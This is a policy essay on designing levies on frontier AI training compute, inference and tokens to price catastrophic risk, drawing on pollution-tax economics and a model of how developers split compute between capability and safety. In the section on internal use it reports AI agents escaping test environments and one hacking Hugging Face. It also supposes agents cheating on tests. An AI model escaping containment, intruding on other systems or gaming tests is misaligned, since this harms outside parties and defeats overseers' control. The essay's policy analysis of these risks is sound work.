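Suppose the 1% risk comes from 1,000 large training runs. If each run adds one chance in 100,000, the correct levy is $50 million a run. If a single run carries all the risk, the levy should be $50 billion on that run and zero on the rest. Experts surveyed about the total risk would answer 1% in both cases. Dividing the total by the number of runs, or of FLOPs, gives the average risk, which is a safe basis for a levy only when the runs are alike.

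The eight-point gap between the Forecasting Research Institute's slow and rapid scenarios has the same problem. It covers many training runs, along with better algorithms and wider use, and the forecasters did not assign a share to any of them.

Baumol and Oates (1971) point out in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment* that the right tax rate is the marginal harm that would remain after everyone had adjusted to the tax. In their example, one more unit of a factory's output does 50 cents of damage today but would do only 20 cents once the factory had installed the right smoke controls. The correct tax is 20 cents, and a tax of 50 cents would cut output too far. For AI, the authority would need to know the risk from one more run after developers had responded to the tax, which nobody has observed. It could start from today's damage and correct the rate as the damage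 changed, but Baumol and Oates warn that such corrections may never reach the right rate. They also require measuring the damage repeatedly, which is impossible with a catastrophe.

### One run, four levies

An example with a single training run of 10^27 FLOP shows how much the rate depends on the added risk. All the inputs are assumptions.

- The developer rents chips like Nvidia's H100, which can do about 10^15 FLOP a second.
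- The chips average 40% of that speed, or 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP an hour.
- Each chip costs $2 an hour.

The run then takes about 700 million chip-hours and costs about $1.4 billion, without counting staff or failed experiments.

Two dollars an hour is now a low price for renting an H100. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which draws on a survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, puts one-year contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts completed rentals at $2.74 in mid-October and the median advertised rate at $3.53. At $2.74 an hour, the run would cost $1.9 billion, and a given levy would be about a quarter smaller as a share of the cost. But newer chips do the same computation for less money, so $2 is still a fair round figure for a frontier developer.

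The example covers two disasters. One does $5 trillion of damage, and the other is human extinction, valued at $8 quadrillion, or $1 million for each of eight billion people. The $1 million per person is a tenth of the American figure, to allow for lower incomes elsewhere. Using the full figure would make the extinction levies ten times as high.

| Disaster | Probability the run adds | Levy on the run | Dollars per FLOP | Dollars per 10^18 FLOP | Levy relative to compute cost |
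|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | $5 billion | 5 × 10^-18 | $5.00 | 3.6 times |
| $5 trillion | 1 in 100,000 | $50 million | 5 × 10^-20 | $0.05 | 3.6% |
| Extinction | 1 in 100,000 | $80 billion | 8 × 10^-17 | $80.00 | 57 times |
| Extinction | 1 in 10 million | $0.8 billion | 8 × 10^-19 | $0.80 | 57% |

The compute itself costs about $1.40 per 10^18 FLOP.

The highest rate is 1,600 times the lowest. Developers would hardly notice the lowest, given that H100 contract prices rose almost 40% in five months and SemiAnalysis still found on-demand chips sold out. The highest would almost certainly end runs of this size wherever the tax applied. Averaging the two charges, $50 million and $80 billion, gives about $40 billion, which would still amount to a ban. Whoever sets the rate, whether a legislator or an agency, is therefore deciding whether such runs should continue.

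The law would also have to specify which disasters count toward the levy. A one-in-10-million chance of extinction would justify a levy 16 times as high as a one-in-100,000 chance of a $5 trillion loss, even though the $5 trillion loss is 100 times as likely.

### The first developer and its imitators

A flat tax on petrol charges each motorist about the right amount, because a thousand motorists do roughly a thousand times as much harm to the climate as one. James Lester, responding to the hackathon team's data tax, objected that AI is different because the first company to train a model at a new level of ability adds a good deal of risk, while companies that later train something similar or weaker add less. He argued that once GPT-5 is out, charging $1 billion to train a model as powerful as ChatGPT was in 2023 would make no difference to existential risk.

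Lester suggested taxing only models above some fraction of the current state of the art, such as 30% of its parameters, in proportion to how far they exceed that threshold. The same idea works with compute. If the largest run so far took 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 3 × 10^26. Another run of 10^27 would be taxed on the 7 × 10^26 above the threshold, and a run of 2 × 10^26 would not be taxed. After someone trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 3 × 10^27, and a run of 10^27 would no longer be taxed.

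The objection is convincing if the main danger is that a new kind of system escapes control, because nobody has experience with the first such system. It is less convincing for misuse. Suppose the leading developer has a model that could help design a pathogen but keeps it behind strong safeguards, and two years later an imitator releases an equally capable model for anyone to download. The imitator has probably added more risk than the leader did, yet under a rising threshold it might owe no tax.

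The leader may also add risk indirectly, by showing its rivals what is possible and giving them a reason to hurry. If those rivals pay the tax on their own runs, charging the leader for that risk too would count it twice. If the rivals can't be taxed, the leader's tax should include the risk it adds through them, but that would be very hard to estimate.

### Thresholds

Risk may also jump at some threshold instead of rising smoothly. Suppose that no model trained with less than 2 × 10^27 FLOP can help a novice make a biological weapon, and that every larger model can. A flat rate per FLOP would then overcharge every run below the threshold and undercharge the one that crosses it. If officials knew where the threshold was, they would do better to ban runs that cross it.

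A price per unit is more reasonable because they don't know where the threshold is. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere between 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP, and that crossing it brings a 1% chance of the $5 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $50 billion. If the range is divided into nine steps of 10^27 FLOP, each has a one-in-nine chance of containing the threshold. A developer that extends the largest run so far by one step therefore adds about $5.6 billion of expected harm, or $5.60 per 10^18 FLOP. A second developer that repeats the run adds no expected harm, as in Lester's argument. If tests then show that the first step was safe, eight steps remain and the charge for the next one rises to $6.25 billion.

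But the price depends on the range officials choose. If they think the threshold could be as high as 10^29 FLOP, there are 99 steps and the first charge falls to about $0.5 billion.

Climate economists have the same difficulty with tipping points, such as a temperature beyond which warming does sudden, severe damage. *Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal* (2009), published by DECC, then Britain's energy department, calls the possibility of tipping points a key argument against using marginal damage to appraise individual policies.

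### Runs that a rival would have made

A developer might say that its run adds little risk because somebody else would have trained the same model a few months later. Suppose the run has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing the $5 trillion disaster, and there is a 90% chance that a rival would have made an equally dangerous run anyway. Ignoring the delay, the added risk is then 1 in 10,000, and the levy falls from $5 billion to $500 million.

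The rival can make the same argument. If both get the discount, whichever of them trains the model pays a tenth of the harm, and the levy may not stop either of them. The discount treats the rival's plans as fixed, but the levy would change them too. A tax authority should therefore charge the full amount to whoever makes the run, with no discount for a rival that would also have to pay. This reasoning doesn't apply to a rival in a country without the tax, because the levy would not stop its run.

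A careful developer could even reduce the total risk by building a model before a careless rival does. Strictly, the government should then subsidize the careful developer. But every developer believes it is the careful one, and officials would have to judge the safety of a model that the rival never built.

### Risks that overlap

Extinction can happen only once, so the risks from separate runs don't add up. Ten runs that each carry an independent 10% chance of extinction create a total risk of 65%, not 100%. If the other nine go ahead, the tenth raises the total by only 3.9 percentage points, because one of the others may well have killed everybody anyway. Charging each developer for its full 10% would raise as much money as if extinction were certain. Charging each developer only for the risk it adds would, oddly, lower its bill as its rivals became more dangerous.

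This overlap hardly matters when the risks are small and independent. A thousand independent runs, each with a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, create a total risk of 0.995%, compared with 1% if the risks are simply added. The overlap is much greater if the runs could fail for the same reason. If the ten developers all use the same flawed training method, and there is a 10% chance that the flaw causes a catastrophe, the total risk may be only 10% and the tenth run may add almost nothing to it.

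### Choosing a target and adjusting the tax

The main reply to all these problems is to stop trying to measure marginal harm. Baumol and Oates propose that the government choose a "somewhat arbitrary" standard, such as a minimum level of oxygen in a river, and tax waste at whatever rate achieves it. If the river is still too dirty after a year, the government raises the tax. This method reaches the chosen level of pollution at the lowest cost, but it doesn't determine which level is best.

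Suppose a government wants two AI developers to drop four of their planned 10^27 FLOP runs between them. Developer A would lose $1 billion by dropping its least valuable run, $2 billion by dropping the next, then $3 billion and $4 billion. Developer B's runs are worth more, so it would lose $3 billion on the first, $6 billion on the second and $9 billion on the third. Ordering each to drop two would cost them $12 billion in all. If the government instead charges $2.50 per 10^18 FLOP, or $2.5 billion a run, A drops two and B drops none. The government still wants two more dropped, so it raises the rate to $3.50. Now A drops three and B drops one, at a total cost of $9 billion. The government can reach this result without finding out what any run is worth.

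Real savings can be larger. Baumol and Oates cite an estimate by Allen Kneese and Blair Bower that uniform charges would achieve a given level of water quality for about half the cost of direct controls. (Tradable permits can also reach a chosen standard cheaply, as *Efficiency without Optimality*, a history of pollution pricing in the late 1960s, explains.)

The proof that the tax gives the lowest cost doesn't require firms to maximise profit. A company that cares more about growth will still avoid paying more than it must for whatever it produces. This helps the proof apply to AI, where several developers have aims other than profit. But the proof does require that no firm can influence the tax rate or the prices of what it buys, and frontier developers are few and very large. One of them could train less this year to keep next year's rate low, or train more than it needs to raise the rate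 for a poorer rival. They also affect chip prices. SemiAnalysis reports that AI labs dominate the market for four- and five-year rentals and keep older chips off the shorter-term market by renewing their contracts.

Those long contracts would also slow down the trial and error. A developer committed to paying for its chips until 2031 may not cut back much in the first year of a tax, and the government could mistake the delay for a sign that the rate is too low. A more serious problem is that if the rate is too low and a developer crosses a dangerous threshold, the government may not get to try again, whereas a polluted river can recover after a bad year.

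Baumol and Oates recommend standards "only sparingly", where the harm is large and clear and cutting the activity doesn't cost too much. They thought smoke and sewage met both conditions. AI meets them only for people who already think the risk is high. Suppose a run is worth $3 billion. If it adds $5 billion of expected harm, stopping it is a gain, but if it adds $50 million, stopping it wastes almost the whole $3 billion. So the government can use this method without a precise estimate of the harm, but it needs good reason to believe that developers are doing too much.

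### How Britain values carbon

Britain has based its carbon price on an emissions target since 2009. Before then, officials based it on the damage emissions do. The price was £25.50 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2007 and rose by 2% a year above inflation, which would have taken it to about £60 in 2050. But estimates of the damage ranged from zero to more than about £270 per tonne of carbon dioxide (£1,000 per tonne of carbon), and they left out effects such as mass migration from flooded countries.

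DECC replaced this with the cost of meeting the country's legal targets, which then included an 80% cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2050. In simplified terms, analysts rank the ways of cutting emissions from cheapest to most expensive and go down the list until the cuts add up to the target. The carbon value is the cost per tonne of the last measure they need. The new figure for 2050 was £200, more than three times what the old method would have given.

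In 2009 UK officials expected the value of avoiding a tonne of emissions in 2020 to be £60 in sectors outside the European carbon market. Parliament tightened the target to net zero in 2019, and the government's *Valuation of greenhouse gas emissions* (2021) put the value for 2020 at £241. Inflation explains only a small part of the increase, and cheaper wind power and batteries should have pushed the figure down. The value rose mainly because the country had promised to cut emissions further, not because each tonne did four times as much damage.

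The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025) gives the latest figures, £273 for 2025 and £398 for 2050. Officials also test their decisions with values 50% higher and 50% lower, so the top of the range is three times the bottom. The damage estimates vary much more widely.

Officials use these values, which are not taxes, to judge whether a new road or a heating rule is worth its cost. The UK government says the values have no effect on private companies unless a separate policy creates an incentive. The British example shows that a government can use a target-based price for many years and revise it in public, but it leaves open whether a tax at that price would meet the target.

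### What a target-based rate gives up

The economists who reviewed Britain's change in 2009 mostly accepted it. Watkiss (2009), in *Peer Review of the Proposed Revised Approach to Carbon Valuation*, called it "reasonable and pragmatic", because the government had not based its targets on damage estimates, and a price based on those estimates could easily miss the targets. But Helm (2009), in *Peer Review*, pointed out that the new values can only be used to find the cheapest way to meet a target. Judging whether the target is sensible still requires an estimate of the damage. A third reviewer, Ackerman, thought those estimates were too poor to play much of a role, according to the UK government's *Response of Government Economists to Peer Review Comments* (2009).

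An AI levy set this way would have the same limitation. If chips became cheaper and developers wanted more of them, the government would have to raise the rate to hold the target, even if each FLOP were no more dangerous. Its only reason for charging $3.50 rather than $1 would be that $1 had not reduced training to the chosen level. If the target were too strict, the rate would also stop some runs whose benefits exceeded their harm.

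Britain derived its emissions target from a tolerable level of risk. Its climate advisers wanted to keep the chance of 4°C of warming by 2100 below 1%, so they worked out which paths of global emissions would achieve that and then calculated Britain's share. A legislature could decide to tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance of an AI catastrophe each year, but nobody can say how many FLOPs that would allow. The target would probably be an amount of compute instead, such as a limit on the growth of the largest training run, and its usefulness would depend on how well compute tracks danger.

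Baumol and Oates suggest reconsidering the standard once its cost is known, and the tax rate makes this fairly easy. At $3.50 per 10^18 FLOP, a developer pays $3.5 billion for a run of 10^27 FLOP. That equals the expected harm if the run adds a 7 in 10,000 chance of a $5 trillion disaster, or about a 1 in 2.3 million chance of extinction, valued at $8 quadrillion. Legislators should loosen the target if they think the true risk is far lower than this and tighten it if they think the risk is far higher.

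## Training compute, inference and tokens as measures of danger

An ideal levy would tax danger directly, as the better tax on the dye factory taxed dead fish. Nobody can measure danger, so every proposal taxes something that may rise and fall with it. Faivre and Cen warn that when this substitute tracks the harm poorly, the tax charges too little for some harmful work and too much for some useful work.

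### What a tax base needs

The tax authority has to be able to measure the tax base, and the base has to rise and fall closely with the harm. The payer also has to be able to reduce the base by behaving more safely. In the dye example, the dye was easy to measure, but installing the filter stopped the damage without lowering the tax bill.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law applies to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on all three criteria, but they only concern measurement.

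| Tax base | Ease of measurement | Link to catastrophic risk | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | Fairly easy, from cloud records and the model's design | Rough, since large runs produce most new abilities | Cheap copies, and heavier use of a finished model |
| All data-center compute | Easy, from meters and bills | Weak, since most of the work is harmless | Small private clusters |
| Chips | Very easy for new ones, at the factory or the border | Weak, for the same reason | Smuggled chips, and those bought before the tax |
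| Tokens sold | Easy where customers pay by the token, harder where the model's reasoning is hidden | Follows some misuse but not accidents inside a laboratory | Internal use, and models that people run themselves |

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, so a tax on new chips would be the simplest to collect. But a weather service would pay as much per chip as a frontier developer. At the earlier example's rate of $3.50 per 10^18 FLOP, a levy collected at sale would add about $177,000 to the price of a chip like the H100, assuming the chip runs 80% of the time for five years at 40% of its full speed. Once the owner had paid it, the tax would give them no reason to choose safe work over dangerous work.

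### Why compute is the usual choice

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) compares compute to enriched uranium because both can be counted, detected and kept from people, and both have concentrated supply chains. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues add that a developer can estimate a training run's compute before starting it. Outsiders can check the figure without seeing the company's secrets. Using more compute also costs more, so a levy on it falls mainly on the developers with the most money.

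There are two ways to measure a training run, and an inspector can check one against the other. The first uses the model's design:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each training token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to process it and about four more to work out how to adjust the model. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The second method estimates compute from the hardware used. At the speeds assumed above, the same run should take about 25 million chip-hours. If the data center's records show 50 million, the developer would need to explain the difference.

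Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), who argue for token taxes in *Position*, note that the largest cloud companies already log how much compute their customers use and whether it goes to training or inference. Compute use is harder to check when developers spread the work over many sites, which has become more practical, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Compute is also related to what a model can do. Researchers have found that models trained with more compute make fewer errors in predicting text, and the improvement follows a fairly regular curve, called a scaling law. More capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. The case for taxing compute therefore depends on how closely compute tracks capability and how closely capability tracks danger, and both relationships are loose.

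### Compute thresholds in law

Several laws already rely on the first link. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a figure still in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). A provider can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities don't justify it (Technology's Legal Edge). The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Since August 2, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

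California's threshold is ten times as high, at 10^26 operations, and the heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York now uses the same two figures. Its original RAISE Act also covered models that imitate a frontier model and set a minimum cost in dollars, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended version drops both provisions. The 400-billion-parameter model above would fall under the European presumption but not either state's law.

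These thresholds identify models that deserve a closer look. An earlier paper, also called *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommends using them only for that purpose and then evaluating the models they identify. Erben and colleagues would use them to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

A compute threshold only has to rank models in roughly the right order of danger, but a tax has to be roughly proportional to the danger each model adds. A developer whose harmless model crosses a threshold has to do some testing and paperwork. Under a tax of $3.50 per 10^18 FLOP, that developer would owe $3.5 billion if the model took 10^27 FLOP to train. The thresholds are therefore good evidence that governments can measure compute, but they provide little support for using FLOP to price danger.

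### The same capability for less compute

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the tax rate is fixed, the tax on that capability falls just as fast. If a developer pays $3.5 billion in tax on a model today, a newcomer training an equally capable model two years later would pay $389 million at the slow end of the range and less than $1 million at the fast end.

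The government could raise the rate every year to compensate. After one year, $3.50 would have to rise to either $10.50 or $210, depending on which estimate is right. An error in the annual increase would soon make the rate far too high or too low, however carefully the government had set the original. The higher rate would also raise the cost of ordinary computing if the tax covered it.

This matters less if the main worry is the first system of a new kind, because frontier developers usually use the compute saved by better algorithms to build something stronger, so the most advanced model of a given year tends to come from one of the larger runs. It matters more if the worry is that a model can help someone make a pathogen. The same model is just as dangerous when it takes a thousandth of the compute to train, and many more people can afford to train it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory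 threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) shows how slowly officials may respond. In April, tens of models were expected to pass the European threshold within months, but the Commission had not committed to updating it, even though Article 51 requires an update when one is necessary.

A compute levy also gives developers a reason to speed up this process. They can lower their bill by training fewer or smaller models, as the government wants, or by finding algorithms that need less compute. A carbon tax does no harm by encouraging efficient engines, but a more efficient training method puts dangerous models within reach of smaller groups. Barnett considers this loss of control "almost impossible" to reverse once the method is known. Developers already look for such methods because compute is expensive, so a small levy would probably add little to the effort, though a levy several times the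 cost of the compute could add a lot.

### Capability from outside pretraining

Until about 2024, most of a language model's ability came from pretraining, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Developers now add long periods of reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as writing a program, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Erben and colleagues conclude that this and other changes have weakened the correlation between pretraining compute and capability.

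A levy can include reinforcement learning in the compute it counts. SB 53 already counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. Erben and colleagues suggest counting all computation that contributes directly to changing the deployed model's parameters. There will still be disputes over what counts, because much of the computation in reinforcement learning is the model producing attempts, which looks like ordinary inference at the chip level. A company might call a large batch of practice attempts "product testing" if the tax on inference were lower.

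Reasoning at inference is harder to include. A model can work on a problem for a long time before it answers, or try many times and keep the best attempt, and both improve the result without more training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an example in which an ability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training takes only 10^24, because extra compute at inference makes up the difference. At $3.50 per 10^18 FLOP, the training levy would fall from $350 million to $3.5 million. Ansari finds that the thresholds in the European rules, the former American executive order and Britain's emerging code all ignore inference. California's threshold also counts only training. Barnett notes in favour of compute taxes that dangerous amounts of reasoning may need large clusters, and a levy on all the AI work done in large clusters would cover them.

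Copying a stronger model is the cheapest way to gain advanced abilities. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The student can't go beyond the frontier this way, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the method spreads advanced abilities quickly, even when the teacher's owner keeps its weights secret. If the student needs a hundredth of the teacher's compute, its developer owes a hundredth of the tax. The law could add some of the teacher's compute to the student's total. That would work when a company distills its own model, but a company that copied a rival's answers without permission would probably not report it.

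Fine-tuning creates a similar mismatch. It can remove the safeguards a developer has trained into a model. It typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to Ansari's companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, the levy on that fine-tuning would be less than $35 million, even if the fine-tuning added most of the danger.

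### Equal compute and unequal danger

Two developers can also use the same amount of compute and produce models that differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Ansari cites Hooker's argument that the relation between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute doesn't always bring more risk. Suppose one developer removes material about cyberattacks from its training data, which makes its model worse at hacking. A tax on training FLOP would reduce that developer's bill only to the extent that it trained on less text.

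The example also gives some support to taxing capability in general. If the new model is much larger than the company's previous one, it could still be better at hacking without that material, because it is better at programming. And if the company publishes the model's weights, other people can try to train the missing knowledge back in.

Models trained with the same compute can differ in behaviour as well as in knowledge. If one developer's agents cheated on 1% of the tasks in a test and another's cheated on half of them, both developers would owe the same training tax. A third developer that trained its model with less compute would owe less, even if its agents cheated even more often.

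Cheating on a test isn't a catastrophe, of course. A weak model that cheats constantly may be less of a threat than a very strong one that cheats once in a hundred runs, and compute says something about strength. But a levy that ignores conduct altogether leaves out part of the danger. (A government could adjust the rate according to test results.)

A flat levy on compute would also tax the compute that makes AI safer. Developers use compute to search for dangerous behaviour, to study what happens inside a model and to monitor models in use. If a monitoring model a tenth the size of the main model reads all of the main model's output, it adds about 10% to both the computing bill and the tax. An exemption for safety work would be hard to define, because the training that teaches a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful, and every developer would want to classify that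 training as safety work.

### Taxing training or taxing use

The risk of misuse grows as more people use a model, because any of them could be planning an attack. But a catastrophe can also start before the developer has sold any tokens, if thieves steal the finished model or the system evades control during testing.

This suggests a charge in two parts. For example, a model might add $300 million of expected harm through theft or escape, regardless of how much customers use it, and another 20 cents of expected harm through misuse for every million tokens. If customers use 1,000 trillion tokens, the expected harm from misuse is $200 million and the total is $500 million. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens would raise the same amount, but it would charge too much for each extra use and nothing for a model stolen before it went on sale. A training tax of $500 million would cover the danger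 before sale, but the developer would then pay nothing more if its sales doubled.

Even the 20 cents is an average over billions of harmless requests and perhaps a handful of terrible ones. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a million tokens from the 400-billion-parameter model take 8 × 10^17 FLOP. At $3.50 per 10^18 FLOP, the tax is $2.80. An attacker who had the model try a problem 1,000 times, at 10,000 tokens a try, would pay $28 in tax, which would not stop anyone. A tax on use can make the company sell less, but it does little to distinguish the attacker from other users.

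The government could also collect a levy on training more easily than one on inference. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but Barnett notes that the finished model can run on a single cluster of only a few chips. A training levy would cover a small number of very large computations, while an inference levy would have to cover enormous numbers of small requests. Ansari warns that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring training does not. Of the 20 tools for governing inference in Ansari's review, 15 use technology already in commercial service, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs a model itself.

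But a levy on training alone leaves out most of the computing. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a ratio of about one unit of training compute to four of inference compute and predicts that the share of inference will grow. At that ratio, a levy that taxed both at the same rate would collect about 80% of its revenue from people using finished models, mostly for work with no connection to catastrophe.

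### Work that nobody sells

A token tax at the point of sale also wouldn't cover developers' use of their own models to write software, run experiments and do AI research, because no sale takes place. This gap matters more for catastrophic risk than for revenue. Barnett argues that a model able to automate AI research could bring rapid progress through inference alone. All of that progress could take place inside one company and go untaxed.

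Accidents in 2026 showed that internal work can harm outsiders. Both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and got into other systems. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had cited that summer's escapes in calling for international cooperation on AI safety. Since no customer was paying for the tests, a sales tax on tokens would have raised nothing from them. A compute levy would have taxed the chips used, but it would have charged just as much if the agents had stayed in their test environments.

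SB 53 offers a partial model for taxing internal use. It requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A tax law could likewise require developers to declare the tokens they use internally and pay tax as if they had sold them, but inspectors would have no customer bills to check against the declared figures.

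Open-weight models create the same problem outside the laboratory, because anyone with enough chips can download the weights and run the model without buying tokens. Irwin and colleagues call this a core issue for their proposal and suggest an international registry of advanced chips, along with monitoring built into the hardware. These measures might detect a data center with thousands of chips, but would be much less likely to detect a small private cluster. For an open-weight model, training is therefore the last point at which a government can be fairly sure of charging the developer. The training levy would have to include the expected harm from everything people might later do with the weights, and it would come too late for models already public.

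Exemptions would widen the gap between the tax and the danger. Irwin and colleagues want to tax tokens only in final consumption, and Korinek and Lockwood give similar advice, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be untaxed. This exemption suits a tax meant to raise revenue, but a business customer can misuse a model or lose control of an agent just as a consumer can.

### Auditing tokens

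Even the tokens that companies do sell are difficult to count. Each family of models divides text into tokens in its own way, and the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others, so a token isn't a fixed unit like a kilowatt-hour. Many models also produce reasoning that the customer never sees. A company could bill its customers for more tokens than it used while reporting fewer to the tax office, or run a cheaper model than it claims.

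Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies audit the AI developers who rent their chips, in up to three steps.

1. The cloud company counts tokens from its own logs, without looking inside the model, and compares the total with the developer's figure.
2. If that fails, the developer pays a standard amount based on the average use for that type of model, an idea borrowed from Norway. A company that reports 600 tokens an answer when the norm is 1,000 would pay for 1,000.
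3. If the standard amount doesn't work either, the developer has to show independent auditors how the model produced its answers, so that they can count the tokens directly.

Irwin and colleagues admit that the first two audit steps are unsolved research problems, so for now every audit would have to go to the third, which requires companies to reveal their most valuable secrets. They would apply the same rules when a cloud company also develops AI models, which amounts to asking the company to audit itself.

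They concede that a FLOP tax may be easier to audit, since an inspector can calculate FLOP from chips, hours and electricity, whatever language the customer writes in. They also concede that the EU already uses FLOP as a stand-in for capability and risk. But they prefer tokens, partly because a token tax can vary by type of model. They also argue that FLOP is unstable. If a developer halves the computing behind a 1,000-token answer, the FLOP tax falls by half, although the answer replaces just as much human work.

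Their concern is lost jobs and tax revenue, but the last point also applies to danger, since an agent that can break into a bank with half the compute isn't half as dangerous. A flat tax on tokens has the opposite fault, because it charges a small translation program as much per token as the most capable model, while a tax on inference FLOP charges more for the larger model.

Irwin and colleagues would accept a tax that combines FLOP and tokens. For catastrophic risk, most of the charge should fall on FLOP, because it covers training, internal use and the inference done in large data centers. Customers' token bills would be most useful as evidence of how much computing a developer had actually done.

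## How a higher price of compute changes spending on safety

A levy charged mostly on FLOP works by raising the price of compute, so its effect depends on how developers respond. For example, a levy of $1.40 per 10^18 FLOP doubles the cost of the earlier example run, from $1.4 billion to $2.8 billion. The added $1.4 billion equals the expected harm if the run adds about a 3 in 10,000 chance of a $5 trillion disaster.

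The developer can train fewer models or smaller ones, which lowers the risk if danger grows with size. It can look for methods that need less compute, but these methods also help dangerous abilities spread. Or it can pass the cost on to its customers. In the market that *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes, customers can then switch to another model or use fewer tokens for each piece of work.

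The developer can also change how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safe. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. A flat levy raises the cost of all these uses equally, and the developer decides which to cut. If the developer cuts safety testing, the levy could make a smaller model more dangerous than the larger one would have been.

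### A race between buyers of compute

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model of this choice. Rival developers buy compute at a given price, and each divides what it buys between performance and safety. Two production functions turn the compute into results:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

odds of safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

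Odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90% chance that the developer doesn't cause a disaster. The other symbols are as follows.

- A and B are the developer's productivity at safety and at performance.
- β is how strongly performance responds to compute. At β = 0.5, four times the compute doubles performance.
- α is how strongly the odds of safety respond to compute spent on safety.
- θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. At θ = 2, doubling performance cuts the odds of safety to a quarter unless the developer does more safety work. At θ = 0, performance makes no difference, and below zero it helps, as it might if customers refused to buy self-driving cars that weren't safe.

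The developers compete for a prize, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. With performance of 3 against a rival's 1, a developer wins three times out of four. In the main version of the model any developer can cause a disaster, so if two developers each have odds of 9 to 1, the chance that neither does is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. A disaster cancels the prize and costs every developer an amount d. Each developer therefore maximises

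(chance of no disaster × chance of winning) − (chance of disaster × d) − (price × compute bought)

with the prize counted as 1. More performance raises the chance of winning, but it also makes a disaster likelier, and the developer bears only its own part of that loss.

### When a higher price helps

For identical rivals, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price makes a safe outcome likelier if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Substituting the first production function into the second shows why. The odds of safety rise with safety compute to the power α and fall with performance compute to the power θβ. If a developer halves both, the odds change by a factor of 2^(θβ − α), which is above 1 only when θβ is greater than α. (The paper's introduction words the condition the other way round, but its equations and its formal claim agree on this version.)

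Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the critical value of θ is 1. If a developer with odds of 9 to 1 halves both inputs, its odds rise to about 12.7 to 1 when θ is 2 and fall to about 7.6 to 1 when θ is 0.5.

These figures hold the split between safety and performance fixed, but developers would change it. The third row of the table gives the model's solution when the price of compute doubles and two identical rivals choose again, assuming a disaster costs half as much as the prize is worth.

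| | θ = 2 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer's odds of safety before the tax | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Both inputs halved, split held fixed | 12.7 to 1 | 7.6 to 1 |
| Price doubled, developers choose the split | 9.7 to 1 | 8.0 to 1 |
| Chance of disaster before the tax | 19% | 19% |
| Chance of disaster after the price doubles | 17.8% | 21.0% |

Total compute roughly halves in both cases, but the chance of disaster changes by only one or two percentage points. When θ is 2, weaker models are safer, so each developer sees less need for safety work and cuts safety's share of its compute from 67% to 60%. When θ is 0.5, the developers become less safe and partly offset this by raising the safety share from 33% to 36%. How much developers adjust this share depends on the disaster cost. With no disaster cost, the odds in the first case would reach 10.6 to 1.

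Even where the tax helps, then, it doesn't help by making anyone work harder on safety. In the θ = 2 case, the compute spent on safety falls by more than half. The gain comes entirely from building less capable systems, and someone who favours a levy because it would push developers to take more precautions will find no support in this model. (Tax relief for safety work would change the calculation.)

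### Different prices for different developers

Jensen and colleagues also let the price vary between developers, as when a cloud company gives one of them a discount. If one developer's price falls far enough while its rival's stays the same, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100%. The rival can no longer compete, so the favoured developer doesn't need to prioritise performance and can spend its cheap compute on safety.

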